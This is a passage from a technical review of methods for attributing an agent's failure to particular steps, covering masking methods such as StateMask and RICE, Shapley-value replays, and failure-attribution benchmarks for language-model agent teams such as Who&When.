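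They then used a 100-step version of SkillLuck to test whether agents could learn the best policy, with 50 repetitions for each setting. A repetition succeeded if the agent gave the best action a probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered, for 200 runs in a row. Without noise, several older methods succeeded at least as often as the new one. HCA failed because both branches ended with the same observation, so the final state didn't show which branch the agent had taken.

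Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward reversed the ranking. The new method then had the highest success rate, all the others got worse, and two standard training algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. Over 100 steps, this noise adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the better branch is worth only about half a point more.

In a similar test, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in 100% of 1,000 repetitions, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. But the new method needs a simulator that it can reset, and it used twice as many simulated steps per run as the others.

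These environments are very small and were built to separate skill from luck. The success rates measure learning rather than explanation. The noise-free result suggests that agents can learn a good policy from credit that is wrong on individual runs. With heavy noise, there are too many errors to average out in the available time.

### Finding critical steps by masking

Other methods were designed from the start to show people which steps matter. *Value-max* ranks steps by their value estimates. *LazyMDP* uses the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all actions. *EDGE* fits a statistical model that predicts the final reward from recorded runs. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) predicts the return from video, then masks parts of the video to find the states that the prediction depends on.

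StateMask tests the agent's actions instead. It trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a different one chosen at random. The mask replaces as many actions as it can while minimising

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. The less likely the mask is to replace the action at a step, the more important the step. In the game Pong, the mask leaves the agent alone when the ball is coming towards its paddle and replaces its actions when the ball is moving away.

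Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games, including StarCraft II and Connect 4. Masking changed the agents' total reward by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. They then used StateMask, EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP to pick the most important continuous stretch in each of 500 recorded runs, made the agent act at random during that stretch, and measured how much the reward changed. In every game, the reward changed more for the stretches StateMask picked than for those the other three methods picked.

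They also tried disrupting the agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, this lowered the agent's winning rate by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask, 63.0 with EDGE, 36.2 with LazyMDP and only 0.4 with Value-max. Value-max's result is what one would expect if a high value marks a moment when the agent is doing well, not one when its next action matters. In Connect 4, StateMask and EDGE were much closer, with drops of 35.4 and 33.3 points.

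These tests favour StateMask because they measure much of what its mask learned to predict, the effect of interfering with the agent's actions. Repairing the agents is a more independent test. When Cheng and colleagues restarted the agents at the critical steps and trained them further, StateMask gave the largest improvement in all four games in their main comparison, but the gains were only 0.47 to 2.42 percentage points. They also showed videos with highlighted steps to 41 people and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. The study measured which explanation people found natural and did not test whether it helped them find a fault.

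*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the mask to improve agents that have stopped learning. It starts some training runs from the most critical state of an earlier run and others from the normal starting point, and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The mix matters because agents trained only from critical states tended to overfit to them. In tests on four simulated robot tasks and four applications, including driving and defending a computer network, RICE improved agents more than StateMask's own repair method did. For this to work, a critical state only has to be a useful place to practise, so the improvement doesn't show that the state contained the cause of a failure.

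RICE also simplifies how the mask learns, using an assumption that matters for explaining failures: in every state, random actions do no better on average than the agent's own. The mask then only has to maximise the reward, plus a bonus for each action it replaces. Cheng and colleagues report that RICE's explanations are about as accurate as StateMask's and that its mask takes less time to train.

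The assumption fails when an agent reliably makes a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the key but always skips the charger. Replacing its action at the charger saves the delivery. StateMask has to keep the reward at its original level of 0, so it does not replace that action and marks the step as important. RICE's mask gains both the reward and the bonus by replacing the action, so it marks the robot's only mistake as unimportant. In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues had tried simply maximising the masked agent's reward, which gave less accurate explanations for poorly trained agents.

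*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends masking to teams by letting several agents share information about masked states. This is meant partly to reduce the computation StateMask requires and partly to handle groups, which StateMask wasn't designed for.

### Masking when there is a backup cause

Suppose now that the robot always skips both the charger and the key. StateMask can replace either action without changing the reward, because the other omission still makes the robot fail. Replacing both would change the reward, because the robot would then finish. The mask therefore replaces one action and marks the other as important. Nothing in its objective favours marking the charger, so the choice depends on chance details of training.

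The result would be the same if the battery died just as the robot reached the locked door. That would be overdetermination rather than preemption, but the mask learns only from rewards, which are the same in both cases.

The late robot wasted ten steps but would have been on time had it wasted only three. The mask can undo six of the wasted steps but must leave four to keep the robot late. It marks those four as important, although any other four of the ten would do as well. In effect, StateMask finds a smallest set of steps that is enough to keep the outcome the same. This resembles the sufficient explanations of the simulated car crashes, but StateMask gives only one such set and doesn't indicate that others exist.

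Masking is even less informative about the original robot, which tosses a fair coin at each stop. Reversing a fair toss leaves the chances even, so the mask can replace both actions without changing the expected reward. Both steps then count as unimportant, although the two tosses determine whether the robot finishes.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in StateMask, which may miss two steps in a run if one helps the agent and the other hurts it by the same amount. Randomising both may leave the total reward unchanged. StateMask could therefore miss both a serious mistake and the later step that made up for it.

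## How is blame divided by replaying a run with steps changed?

If the delivery robot always skips both the charger and the key, a masking method randomly marks one omission as important and the other as unimportant. The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, treats the omissions more evenly by averaging what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes its original purpose as splitting a financial surplus fairly among the producers who created it together.

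### Averaging over every order

In the example of the two self-driving cars that crashed at the snowy junction, braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The crash would have been avoided if either car had stopped. The chance of a crash would therefore have fallen by 0.8 if only the first car had braked, by 0.4 if only the second had, and by 0.88 if both had.

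The first car adds 0.8 if we count it first and 0.48 if we count it after the second car, so it adds 0.64 on average. The second car adds 0.24 on average. Mu and Najib use these averages as the cars' responsibility scores, which add up to the full 0.88.

For the steps of a run, let f(Z) be the effect of changing every step in a set Z. If the run has T steps, the Shapley value of step t is

φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

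The sum covers every set Z of steps that leaves out step t. |Z| is the number of steps in Z, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the steps in Z come before t.

The shares always add up to the total effect. Two steps that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares, and a step that never makes a difference gets nothing. No other formula has these three properties and also ensures that, when one outcome is the sum of two others, each step's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. These rules are sensible for dividing money, but they may not be the right ones for explaining a failure.

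### Replaying one particular run

To explain a single event, f has to describe what happened on that occasion, not what usually happens. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) defines f as the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome on the same occasion with some variables changed. It changes variables in groups because changing them one at a time misses causes when the outcome is overdetermined.

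They tested the definition on programs that recognise coloured digits. Every zero was white, so changing its hue couldn't have had any effect. An older version of the Shapley value, which averages over many images, still gave hue some credit for how one program classified the zeros. Their version could give only a range for hue's credit, but for the zeros that range always included no credit.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's actions. They need a *baseline policy*, which supplies the actions that replace the agent's own. The method works as follows:

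1. Choose a set of steps, Z.
2. Replay the run, and let the baseline policy choose the action at every step in Z. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action if it is in the recorded state, and otherwise follows its own policy.
3. Subtract the replay's return from the actual return to get f(Z).
4. Do the same for other sets, and combine the results with the Shapley formula.

A negative share counts as blame because the action did worse than the baseline. The replay keeps the recorded chance events in the environment only while the state and action match the record. This assumes that every state and action has its own separate noise.

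A run of 13 steps has 8,192 possible sets of steps and a run of 100 has about 10³⁰, so the method has to sample sets for long runs. Each replay helps estimate every step's share. The formula gives the most weight to sets with very few steps or nearly all of them. Uniform sampling would almost never pick such sets, so Li and colleagues pick them more often and correct for this in the average.

### Four criteria for dividing credit

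Li and colleagues set four criteria and argue that their method meets all of them:

- *Causal admissibility:* an action that isn't a cause gets no credit.
- *Causal power:* an action that is a cause gets some credit or blame.
- *Causal normality:* an action gets more credit if the baseline is more likely to choose an alternative that would have changed the result.
- *Causal effect scaling:* with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

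The normality criterion is meant to match how people explain things. Lee and colleagues give the example of a forest fire, which needs both oxygen and lightning. Oxygen is almost always present, so it gets little of the credit.

These criteria use a broad definition of "cause", which includes any action where changing it would change the return under some combination of changes to the other steps. Skipping the key counts, because taking it would have changed the return if the robot had also charged. The Halpern-Pearl definition does not count skipping the key as a cause, so meeting the criteria is not evidence that Shapley values are better at identifying actual causes.

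The causal power criterion is also too strong for the method to always meet. Suppose a robot takes a red parcel to the blue address, and the baseline is an older version of the robot that takes a blue parcel to the red address. Changing only the choice of parcel or only the choice of address would have made the two match, so each choice passes the but-for test. Changing both causes another wrong delivery. Each choice therefore contributes −1 if we change it first and +1 if we change it second. The average is 0, so neither choice gets any blame.

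Li and colleagues overlook this kind of cancelling in their proof. Lee and colleagues make the safer claim that a similar property holds for almost all causal models. Exact cancelling should be rare, but partial cancelling can still make a step's share misleadingly small.

### How the baseline changes the explanation

DoorKey is a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Li and colleagues took a successful run of 13 steps and divided the credit using two baselines.

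With a baseline that acts at random, the credit was almost even across steps, because success depends on a chain of steps that all have to go right. The credit tapered off after the agent opened the door at step 8, since even a random agent becomes more likely to reach the goal by chance as it gets closer. The other baseline can only navigate, heading for the goal by the shortest path and ignoring walls. It would have made the right moves after the door anyway, so those steps got almost no credit. The credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not have made.

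Under both baselines, picking up the key at step 3 got about as much credit as opening the door, even though picking up the key earned no immediate reward. The method can therefore credit an early step that helps only later. But whether walking to the goal mattered depends entirely on the baseline.

Both answers are correct. One explains why the agent succeeded when a random agent would have failed, and the other explains why it succeeded when an agent that could only navigate would have failed. Lee and colleagues make the same point about economic growth of 2%, which needs one explanation if people expected 5% and another if it is compared with that of a country whose economy is shrinking. A chart of credit by step doesn't show which baseline was used, so anyone who presents one should name the baseline.

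Choosing a baseline for a failure is harder, and the obvious options all have drawbacks. A random baseline seldom picks the right alternative, so even a glaring mistake gets little blame. Using an earlier version of the agent as the baseline can reveal what an update broke, but not a mistake that both versions make. A policy known to be correct would be ideal, but the investigator may not have one.

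Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline when they train agents, which shows whether an action was better or worse than what the agent typically does. But if the robot always skips the charger and the key, its own policy would replace each omission with the same omission. Every replay would be identical to the original run, and no step would get any blame. This baseline can therefore assign blame only for mistakes the agent doesn't usually make.

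### Finding the differences that did the damage

An agent can also fail because its environment doesn't behave as expected. Engineers often train agents in a *world model*, a simulator that may be a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The real environment will differ from the model at many steps, but most of the differences are harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a way to find the harmful ones.

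In each replay, the agent's policy stays the same, while the environment behaves as the world model predicts at a chosen set of steps and as it really did at the others. If the return recovers, the differences between the real and predicted behaviour at the chosen steps were harmful. The Shapley formula then divides the lost return among the steps.

A long run has too many steps to treat each one separately from the start, so the method searches from coarse to fine:

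1. Split the run into two halves and treat each half as if it were a single step.
2. Estimate each block's Shapley value.
3. Drop every block whose share, divided by its number of steps, is below a threshold.
4. Halve the remaining blocks and repeat until each block is one step long.

A run of 1,750 steps takes 11 rounds, and the method tries at most 100 sets of blocks in each round. Once few enough blocks remain, it can try every combination, which removes the sampling error.

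In the main example, an agent playing Pong scored 21 in the normal game but only 15 when the screen it saw went black at 15 scattered steps. (An appendix gives the number of blackouts as ten.) The search traced the whole six-point drop to the blackouts at steps 536 and 1311. The agent recovered from the others within a few moves. The blackout at step 536 did not lead to a lost point until around step 600, so someone who looked only at the moment the point was lost would have missed the cause by about 60 steps.

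Li and colleagues also altered CoinRun in two ways. In one version, a coin that looked normal subtracted 10 points from the agent's score instead of adding 10. In the other, wind pushed the agent to the left on about 70% of its jumps, so that it fell short.

They compared their search with a version that treats every step separately in a single round, and with two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP applies Shapley values to the inputs of a machine-learning model, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the effects of changing the inputs. To score each method, they removed the errors it ranked highest and measured how much of the lost return this recovered.

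| Game | Method | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, blackouts | Coarse-to-fine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Single round | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| | LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoinRun, bad coins | Coarse-to-fine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Single round | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
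| | LIME | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoinRun, wind | Coarse-to-fine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Single round | 100% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| | LIME | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0% |

The coarse-to-fine search also needed far fewer replays. For 100 steps of Pong, it needed 28, compared with an average of 750 for the single-round version and 1,020 for SHAP. For 3,000 steps, it needed 156, while none of the other methods recovered anything within the limit of 5,000 replays. On CoinRun, it needed between 28 and 276. In the longest windy run, ten jumps fell short, but repairing two of them restored the full return.

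The last test used runs of up to a million steps, in which an agent walked in circles around a small room before going to a goal. The researchers applied a penalty of 0.1 at one, two or five random steps. Their search found every penalty at every length, and a run 10,000 times longer needed less than five times as many replays. With five penalties, the single-round version already needed more than 100,000 replays at 500 steps. SHAP and LIME never recovered more than about 20% of the lost return.

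### How convincing are these results?

The comparison with the single-round version is the fairest, because both methods use the same kind of replay. It shows that searching from coarse to fine saves a lot of work. The comparison with SHAP and LIME is weaker evidence about those tools. In Li and colleagues' adaptations of them, each rerun drew new random events instead of keeping those of the original run, so they measured which errors tend to do harm rather than which ones did harm in that run.

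The 100% scores on Pong are partly a result of how the test was designed. The researchers set the number of errors to remove at the smallest number that restored the full score under their own method's ranking, then gave the other methods the same number. But they did rerun the game to check, so the finding that removing one or two blackouts was enough is real.

The million-step test avoids this problem because the researchers knew where they had planted the penalties. But each penalty only lowered the reward at its own step and didn't affect later steps, so an engineer could have found them all by comparing the recorded rewards with the expected ones. The test shows how fast the search is, but not that it can trace long chains of cause and effect. The Pong example is better evidence that it can.

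The search also assumes that only a few steps matter and that harmful and helpful errors don't cancel out. With K harmful steps, a round may need as many as 2ᴷ replays to try every combination, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. If a block contains one error that lowers the agent's score by a point and another that raises it by a point, the block's share may be close to zero, in which case the search will drop both errors.

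Li and colleagues suggest running a second search that ignores the sign of each change in the return. This wouldn't help while the two errors are in the same block, because replacing the whole block would still leave the return unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that cancelling is uncommon, since an agent that performs well in its world model usually has more to lose than to gain from surprises. That is plausible for large errors, but an investigator can't check it without looking inside the blocks the search dropped.

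They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover hidden factors that affect several parts of a run at once, and that nobody has yet tried the method on a learned world model. In every experiment, the original game served as the world model and a deliberately altered copy as the real world.

A physical robot would pose a further problem, because nobody can restart the real world from a state the robot never reached. In the experiments, the altered game could show what happened next. With a real robot, the replay would have to continue in the world model, where the later errors would disappear too, so an early step could be blamed for damage that later steps did.

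### Half the blame for the missing key

Suppose the delivery robot has skipped both the charger and the key, and the baseline is a robot that stops at both. The return is 0. Correcting only one omission leaves it at 0, and correcting both raises it to 1. In either order, the second correction brings the whole improvement, so each omission has a Shapley value of −1/2. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, however, only skipping the charger is a cause.

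A different formula wouldn't help if it used the same information. If the battery had died just as the robot reached the locked door, the case would be overdetermination instead of preemption, but, as with masking, the outcomes would be the same. Any score that depends only on those outcomes must therefore be the same in both cases. Equal shares seem right if both causes operated, but not if the robot never reached the door.

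The late robot has the same problem. Each of its ten wasted steps gets a tenth of the blame, even if the customer's system cancelled the order at the fourth step and the last six made no difference. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* notes that the exact value of a responsibility score may mean little, but that scores can still rank events by their causal relevance. Here all ten scores are equal, so they can't rank the first four steps above the last six.

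Li and colleagues' replay rule gives the charger more blame in the coin-tossing robot's case. If the robot charges in the replay, its battery level no longer matches the record, so it tosses a new coin at the key. Under the robot's own equations, the original toss would stay the same.

| Baseline policy | Coin toss at the later stop | Skipping the charger | Skipping the key | Shares if the key comes first (charger, key) |
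|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at both | kept | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Stops at both | new toss after a change | −3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4, −3/4 |
| Robot's own coin-tossing policy | kept | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8, −1/8 |
| Robot's own coin-tossing policy | new toss after a change | −1/4 | 0 | 0, −1/4 |

The last row looks like the Halpern-Pearl verdict but, as with the advantage and RUDDER, it is right only because the charger comes first.

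Choosing a more specific outcome helps here, as it does with the hindsight methods. If we ask why the battery died, the charger gets all the blame whichever stop comes first. We can also hold fixed the fact that the door did not stop the robot, as the Halpern-Pearl definition does. Correcting the charger is then enough to save the run, so the shares are −1 for the charger and 0 for the key. Both solutions use the record of how the robot failed, which the final returns don't include.

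Urbaniak and colleagues build this kind of information into a graded score. Their example is Alice, the woman whom a bank rejects without checking her credit, which is bad. Their method ranks her credit above her gender as a cause of the rejection if it holds no other facts fixed, but ranks her gender first if it also considers cases that hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. Blame can therefore be graded and still take into account which cause operated.

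### When does the difference matter?

The equal shares are useful to an engineer who wants the next delivery to succeed, because any repair must address both omissions. Li and colleagues also test for repair when they remove the errors their method finds and check whether the score recovers. A method that blamed only the charger would fail this test, even though it had correctly identified what stopped the robot.

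Equal shares would be misleading in an incident report. Calling the missing key half responsible suggests that it helped to stop the robot, and the record shows that it didn't. Distinguishing the dead battery from the missing key also matters for checking a diagnosis, because someone who inspects the robot at step 8 should find a dead battery, and nothing about the door would explain why it stopped there.

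People disagree about which answer is right for assigning responsibility. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) look for the smallest groups of people who could have prevented an outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to the same strategy. They use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals. Suzy and Billy could have saved the bottle only if neither had thrown, so each gets half the responsibility, although only Suzy's rock hit it.

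They object that the Halpern-Pearl verdict depends on imagining that Billy throws and his rock doesn't hit, which isn't a choice anyone could have made. They also ask us to imagine two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing about the other. They argue that we would hold both responsible, even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first.

This is a good argument that the assassins are equally guilty, since they made the same choice with the same intention, but it doesn't show that both caused the death. Many legal systems would convict one of murder and the other of attempted murder, which requires knowing whose bullet killed the victim. Dividing blame equally is a reasonable way to judge how people behaved, but it doesn't show who did the harm.

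Alice's case shows why someone might need both answers. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, SHAP tends to divide responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. That fairly describes what would have had to be different for her to get the loan, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit. But if she complains of discrimination, the bank can't defend itself by saying her credit was half the reason, because it never checked her credit.

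## How well can the failing step be found in runs of language-model agents?

Researchers who study language-model agents usually want a program that takes the record of a failed run and identifies one responsible agent and one step, rather than fully dividing the blame. They call this task *failure attribution*. Many of the systems they study are teams, in which one agent might make plans, another browse the web and another write code. Most of these researchers test their programs on Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025).

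### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems, each a team of agents for a single question. Their runs last at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps. One of the questions is when the train that carried the most passengers on a Florida line on 27 May 2019 was due at a particular station.

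Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They read the logs, revisited websites where necessary, and recorded which agent was responsible for the failure, at which step, and why. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and all three discussed those until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce the labels. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, with an accuracy of 53.5%. It named the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for picking a step at random. These figures are averages over short and long runs, and over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

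The predictions were more useful in aggregate than for individual runs. On the long runs, every method attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the experts. A tool that is usually wrong about individual runs can therefore still show an engineer which agent to improve first.

### Which step counts as the failing one?

In Who&When, a mistake is a *decisive error* if correcting it turns the failure into a success. Let Z = 1 if a run τ fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects step t. The failing step is then

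t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

This resembles the but-for test, but the answer depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so correcting one step also corrects all the later ones. Other papers that use the benchmark leave out this adjustment. For example, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let the run continue from the correction, so the same later mistakes could still occur.

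The two wordings give different answers for the delivery robot that skipped both the charger and the key. If the robot would still skip the key after charging, no single correction saves the delivery, so the run has no decisive error. If every later step is also corrected, the robot charges at step 2, takes the key at step 4 and finishes. Correcting the key step doesn't help, because the robot has already passed the charger. This wording therefore correctly identifies skipping the charger as the only decisive error. But if the key comes before the charger, skipping the key becomes the only decisive error, even though the battery still dies before the robot reaches the door.

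Correcting all the later steps also makes it impossible to tell a harmful early mistake from a harmless one. Suppose the robot sounds its horn for no reason at step 1. If we correct that and everything after it, the delivery succeeds, so the horn counts as the earliest decisive error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that avoids this. In its benchmark, TraceElephant, the failing step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Sounding the horn doesn't make failure inevitable, so it isn't the failing step. The definition also differs from Who&When's when one agent should have caught another's mistake. If one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then. In Who&When, the invented fact would be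 the earliest decisive error.

For the robot, though, this definition attributes the failure to whichever stop comes first. If the key comes first, failure becomes inevitable when the robot drives past it, even though the missing key never halts the robot. The definition is also hard to apply literally, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and there is nearly always some continuation, however unlikely, in which it notices its mistake and recovers.

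Two other papers allow the answer to be a set of steps. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set whose correction would produce the right output. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) list every faulty agent with all of its faulty steps. Either approach would identify both of the robot's omissions but would not show that only one of them operated. In both papers, the main test of finding steps still requires a single step as the answer.

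The table adds the robot that wasted ten steps when it could afford to waste only three.

| Definition | Charger first | Key first | Ten wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, later steps as the robot would take them | none | none | none |
| Earliest decisive error, later steps corrected too | charger | key | first wasted step |
| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | charger | key | fourth wasted step |
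| Smallest set whose correction is enough | both | both | any seven |
| All faulty steps | both | both | all ten |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | charger | charger | any seven |

*DCFA* (2026) defends looking for a single decisive error, arguing that it is the most useful place to make a repair. That is true when one repair is enough, but the robot needs two repairs.

### How far can we trust the labels?

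The definitions differ, but most papers test their methods against the same labels, so a high score can't show which definition is right. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the target for these 184 runs as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which is a still looser standard.

The labels also depend on judgment. The experts inferred from the logs what a correction would have done and didn't rerun the systems to check. Zhang and colleagues add that when several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe one, which wasn't necessarily the earliest.

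In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the labels of 29 long runs and considered 14 of them uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these runs, the agents had given up on a plan and started again, so the run contained several attempts, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, a planning agent told the browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

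When an agent makes several attempts in a run, getting any one of them right might have made the run succeed, so each attempt may contain a but-for cause. This resembles the case of the robot that waited at a locked door and could have radioed for help at any time. Choosing the earliest cause is a convention for giving one answer, and doesn't mean that the first attempt mattered more.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 runs whose labels the reviewers considered certain, and in 7% of the other 14. The figures are rough because the samples are so small, but it is unreasonable to expect a tool to match labels that careful readers dispute. For TraceElephant's 220 failed runs, the experts' agreement before discussion was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another expert would probably have agreed with the tools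 on some of their apparent errors.

### Reading the log

Newer models are much better at this task than GPT-4o was. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the logs in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of short runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long runs. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. If those were the sizes, Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 long runs and the two next-best models found it in 10, a negligible difference.

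The early results were weak partly because of the prompt. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the instructions the experts had followed. On long runs, with the correct answer supplied, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%.

Incomplete logs also make the failing step harder to find. Who&When records what each agent wrote but omits some of what it received, such as its instructions and the messages it could see. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to find the failing step reliably in at least 21% of the runs. On TraceElephant, which includes the inputs, the same method found the step in 30% of runs with the full record and 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. This is strong evidence for keeping better logs, because only the logs differed between the two tests.

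The tools are also worse at finding failing steps that occur earlier in a run. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% when the failing step was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first. People are likely to overlook early causes too.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the failing step from the internal activity of small open models as they processed the log. On short runs, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model's internal activity contains information about the failure that its answers leave out.

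That may be partly right, but the comparison is uneven. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier learned from labelled runs, so it could have picked up what labelled steps usually look like. The researchers then increased the influence of the parts of the model that attended most reliably to the failing step. This raised its accuracy to 30.2%, though finding those parts also required labelled runs.

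### Training a model to find the step

Labels take a lot of work to produce, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, generated their own by planting faults in runs and by replaying failed runs with changes to find out which steps mattered. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* reports that they then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 failed runs. This model, also called AgenTracer, found the labelled step in 37.3% of Who&When's short runs and 20.7% of its long ones. Its training data came partly from real interventions, but in use it only reads the log, so its answer isn't checked.

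Other trained tools are smaller and don't write out any reasoning. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) gives every step an error score, based partly on the step's position in the run, and takes 79% less time than the fastest method that uses a language model. ASCon scores each step using the steps around it and the role of the agent that took it. On data from the AgenTracer project, Jiang and colleagues report that ASCon found the failing step in 63.3% of runs, StepFinder in 52.7% and AgenTracer in 22.4%. AgenTracer's score is surprisingly low for a tool trained on data from the same project, so the comparison needs some caution.

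Planted faults also make the task easier to define than it is in practice. If someone adds one fault to a run that would otherwise have succeeded, that fault alone is to blame if the run fails. A tool trained on such runs gets no examples of backup causes like the robot's missing key.

### Tracing errors through a graph

Some methods turn the log into a graph before looking for the cause. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) presents one called CHIEF. A language model divides the run into subtasks, links steps where one uses another's output, and writes down what each subtask should have achieved. It then works backwards from the failure to the step where good inputs first produced a bad result, and rules out mistakes that the agents later corrected. CHIEF attributes the failure to the planning agent if it keeps giving the same order despite repeated errors,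 or to the agent carrying out the plan if that agent keeps failing after the planner changes its approach.

FALAT also labels the links between suspicious steps. A label can show that a later step merely builds on an earlier mistake, introduces a new mistake, or corrects the earlier one, or that no later step used the result. These labels let FALAT discard many suspects before checking whether correcting each remaining one would have produced the right output.

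Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces errors in a similar way but searches separately for loops, in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Without the search for loops, its accuracy on short runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. No single step explains a loop, so EMFA names the first step that started the repetition or kept it going.

Tracing backwards could distinguish the robot's two omissions, because the dead battery leads back to the charger and not to the key. But FALAT's next stage tests whether correcting the suspect would recover the right output, and charging alone would not. An accurate version of FALAT would therefore rule out the key because it had no effect, then rule out the charger because fixing that would not be enough, leaving no suspects.

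In all three methods, a language model judges what would have happened after a correction, and nobody reruns the agents. FAMAS, which Wang and colleagues include in their comparison, instead repeats the whole task many times and analyses what varies between the repeats. This shows which steps tend to go with failure, which is evidence of type causality.

| Method | How it finds the step | Short runs | Long runs | Reruns the agents? |
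|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | | 19.1% | 4.2% | no |
| GPT-4o | reads the log step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | no |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | reads the log | 52.4% | 35.7% | no |
| Opus 4.8 | reads the log | 46.0% | 39.3% | no |
| AgenTracer | trained model reads the log | 37.3% | 20.7% | only for training data |
| FALAT | dependency graph | 46.0% | 29.1% | no |
| CHIEF | dependency graph | 45.6% | 29.3% | no |
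| EMFA | dependency graph | 50.0% | 32.8% | no |
| FAMAS | statistics from repeated runs | 23.8% | 41.4% | yes |

(FAMAS received the correct answers to the questions. When CHIEF received them too, its accuracy on short runs rose to 52.0%.)

EMFA runs on GPT-4o, so the graph seems to help an older model a lot. It is less clear whether graphs still help the newest models much, since these do about as well on their own. FAMAS has the highest score on long runs but uses about 432,000 tokens per run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF and 22,000 for reading the log once.

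Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. On long runs, EMFA found the failing step in 19 of 58 and CHIEF in 17. When Rafi and colleagues ran CHIEF with DeepSeek V3.2, the model its developers had used, it found the step in 10.3% of long runs instead of 29.3%. Different settings may explain this, but the gap between the two measurements of CHIEF is larger than the gaps between CHIEF and competing methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested CHIEF on failures that build up from many small mistakes.

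### Checking the answer by rerunning

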